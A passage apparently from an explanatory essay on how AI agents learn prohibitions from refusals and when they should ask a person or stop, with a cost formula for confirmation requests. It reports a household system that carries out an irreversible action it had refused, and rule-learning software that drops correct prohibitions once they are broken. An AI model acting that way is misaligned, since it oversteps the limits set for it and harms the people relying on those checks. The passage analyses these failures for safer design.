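A system that learns from refusals has the same difficulty with prohibitions. The airline agent in τ-bench gets no refusal when it charges for the wrong number of bags, so its records would list this mistake as a success.

The procedure for discarding needlessly restrictive rules makes matters worse, because it also discards correct prohibitions that the agent has already broken. Suppose a language model correctly suspects that the delivery robot shouldn't enter the file room, and proposes a rule against it. If the records contain even one trip through the room, the software discards the rule because it would have blocked an action that worked. WALL-E 2.0 would discard it too, because the rule predicted a failure that didn't occur.

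To learn a prohibition, an agent needs information about whether an action is harmful or permitted, not just whether it worked. AIR gets this information from its human-written conditions, and Gallego's grid agents got it from a danger signal. Even then, a check, like a robot's safety filter, can't act on information it doesn't receive.

### When an agent should ask or stop

The systems that learn from refusals allow any action that no rule describes. Every function printed in the WALL-E 2.0 paper returns "success" when its rule doesn't apply. That is reasonable in a game where an invalid action wastes one step. For an irreversible action, it would be safer if the agent acted only when a rule explicitly permits it. The hand-written pouring rule does this by listing the things that may get wet. It will sometimes stop the robot from watering an unfamiliar plant, but it will also stop the robot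 from pouring water on a laptop, even if nobody thought to write a rule about laptops.

For the same reason, if the agent runs out of revisions, software shouldn't carry out an irreversible action that it has refused. It should stop and report what remains to be done. The household system instead carries out the refused proposal.

Asking a person is often better than stopping, but it takes their time. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, an agent should ask when

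p · L > c,

assuming that the person will answer correctly. Suppose wrongly deleting a customer's records costs $10,000 and a question costs $5. The agent should then ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 2,000. After 600 deletions without a mistake, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200, so the agent should keep asking. It would need about 6,000 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold, and even those would say little about an unusual request. If the company could restore the records for $20, asking would be worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeded 25%.

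A rule can limit confirmation requests to the cases most likely to need them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers money to family members without asking but requests confirmation for anyone else. Xiao and colleagues suggest having the agent report its confidence and passing uncertain cases to a person. They didn't test this, and it would help only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.
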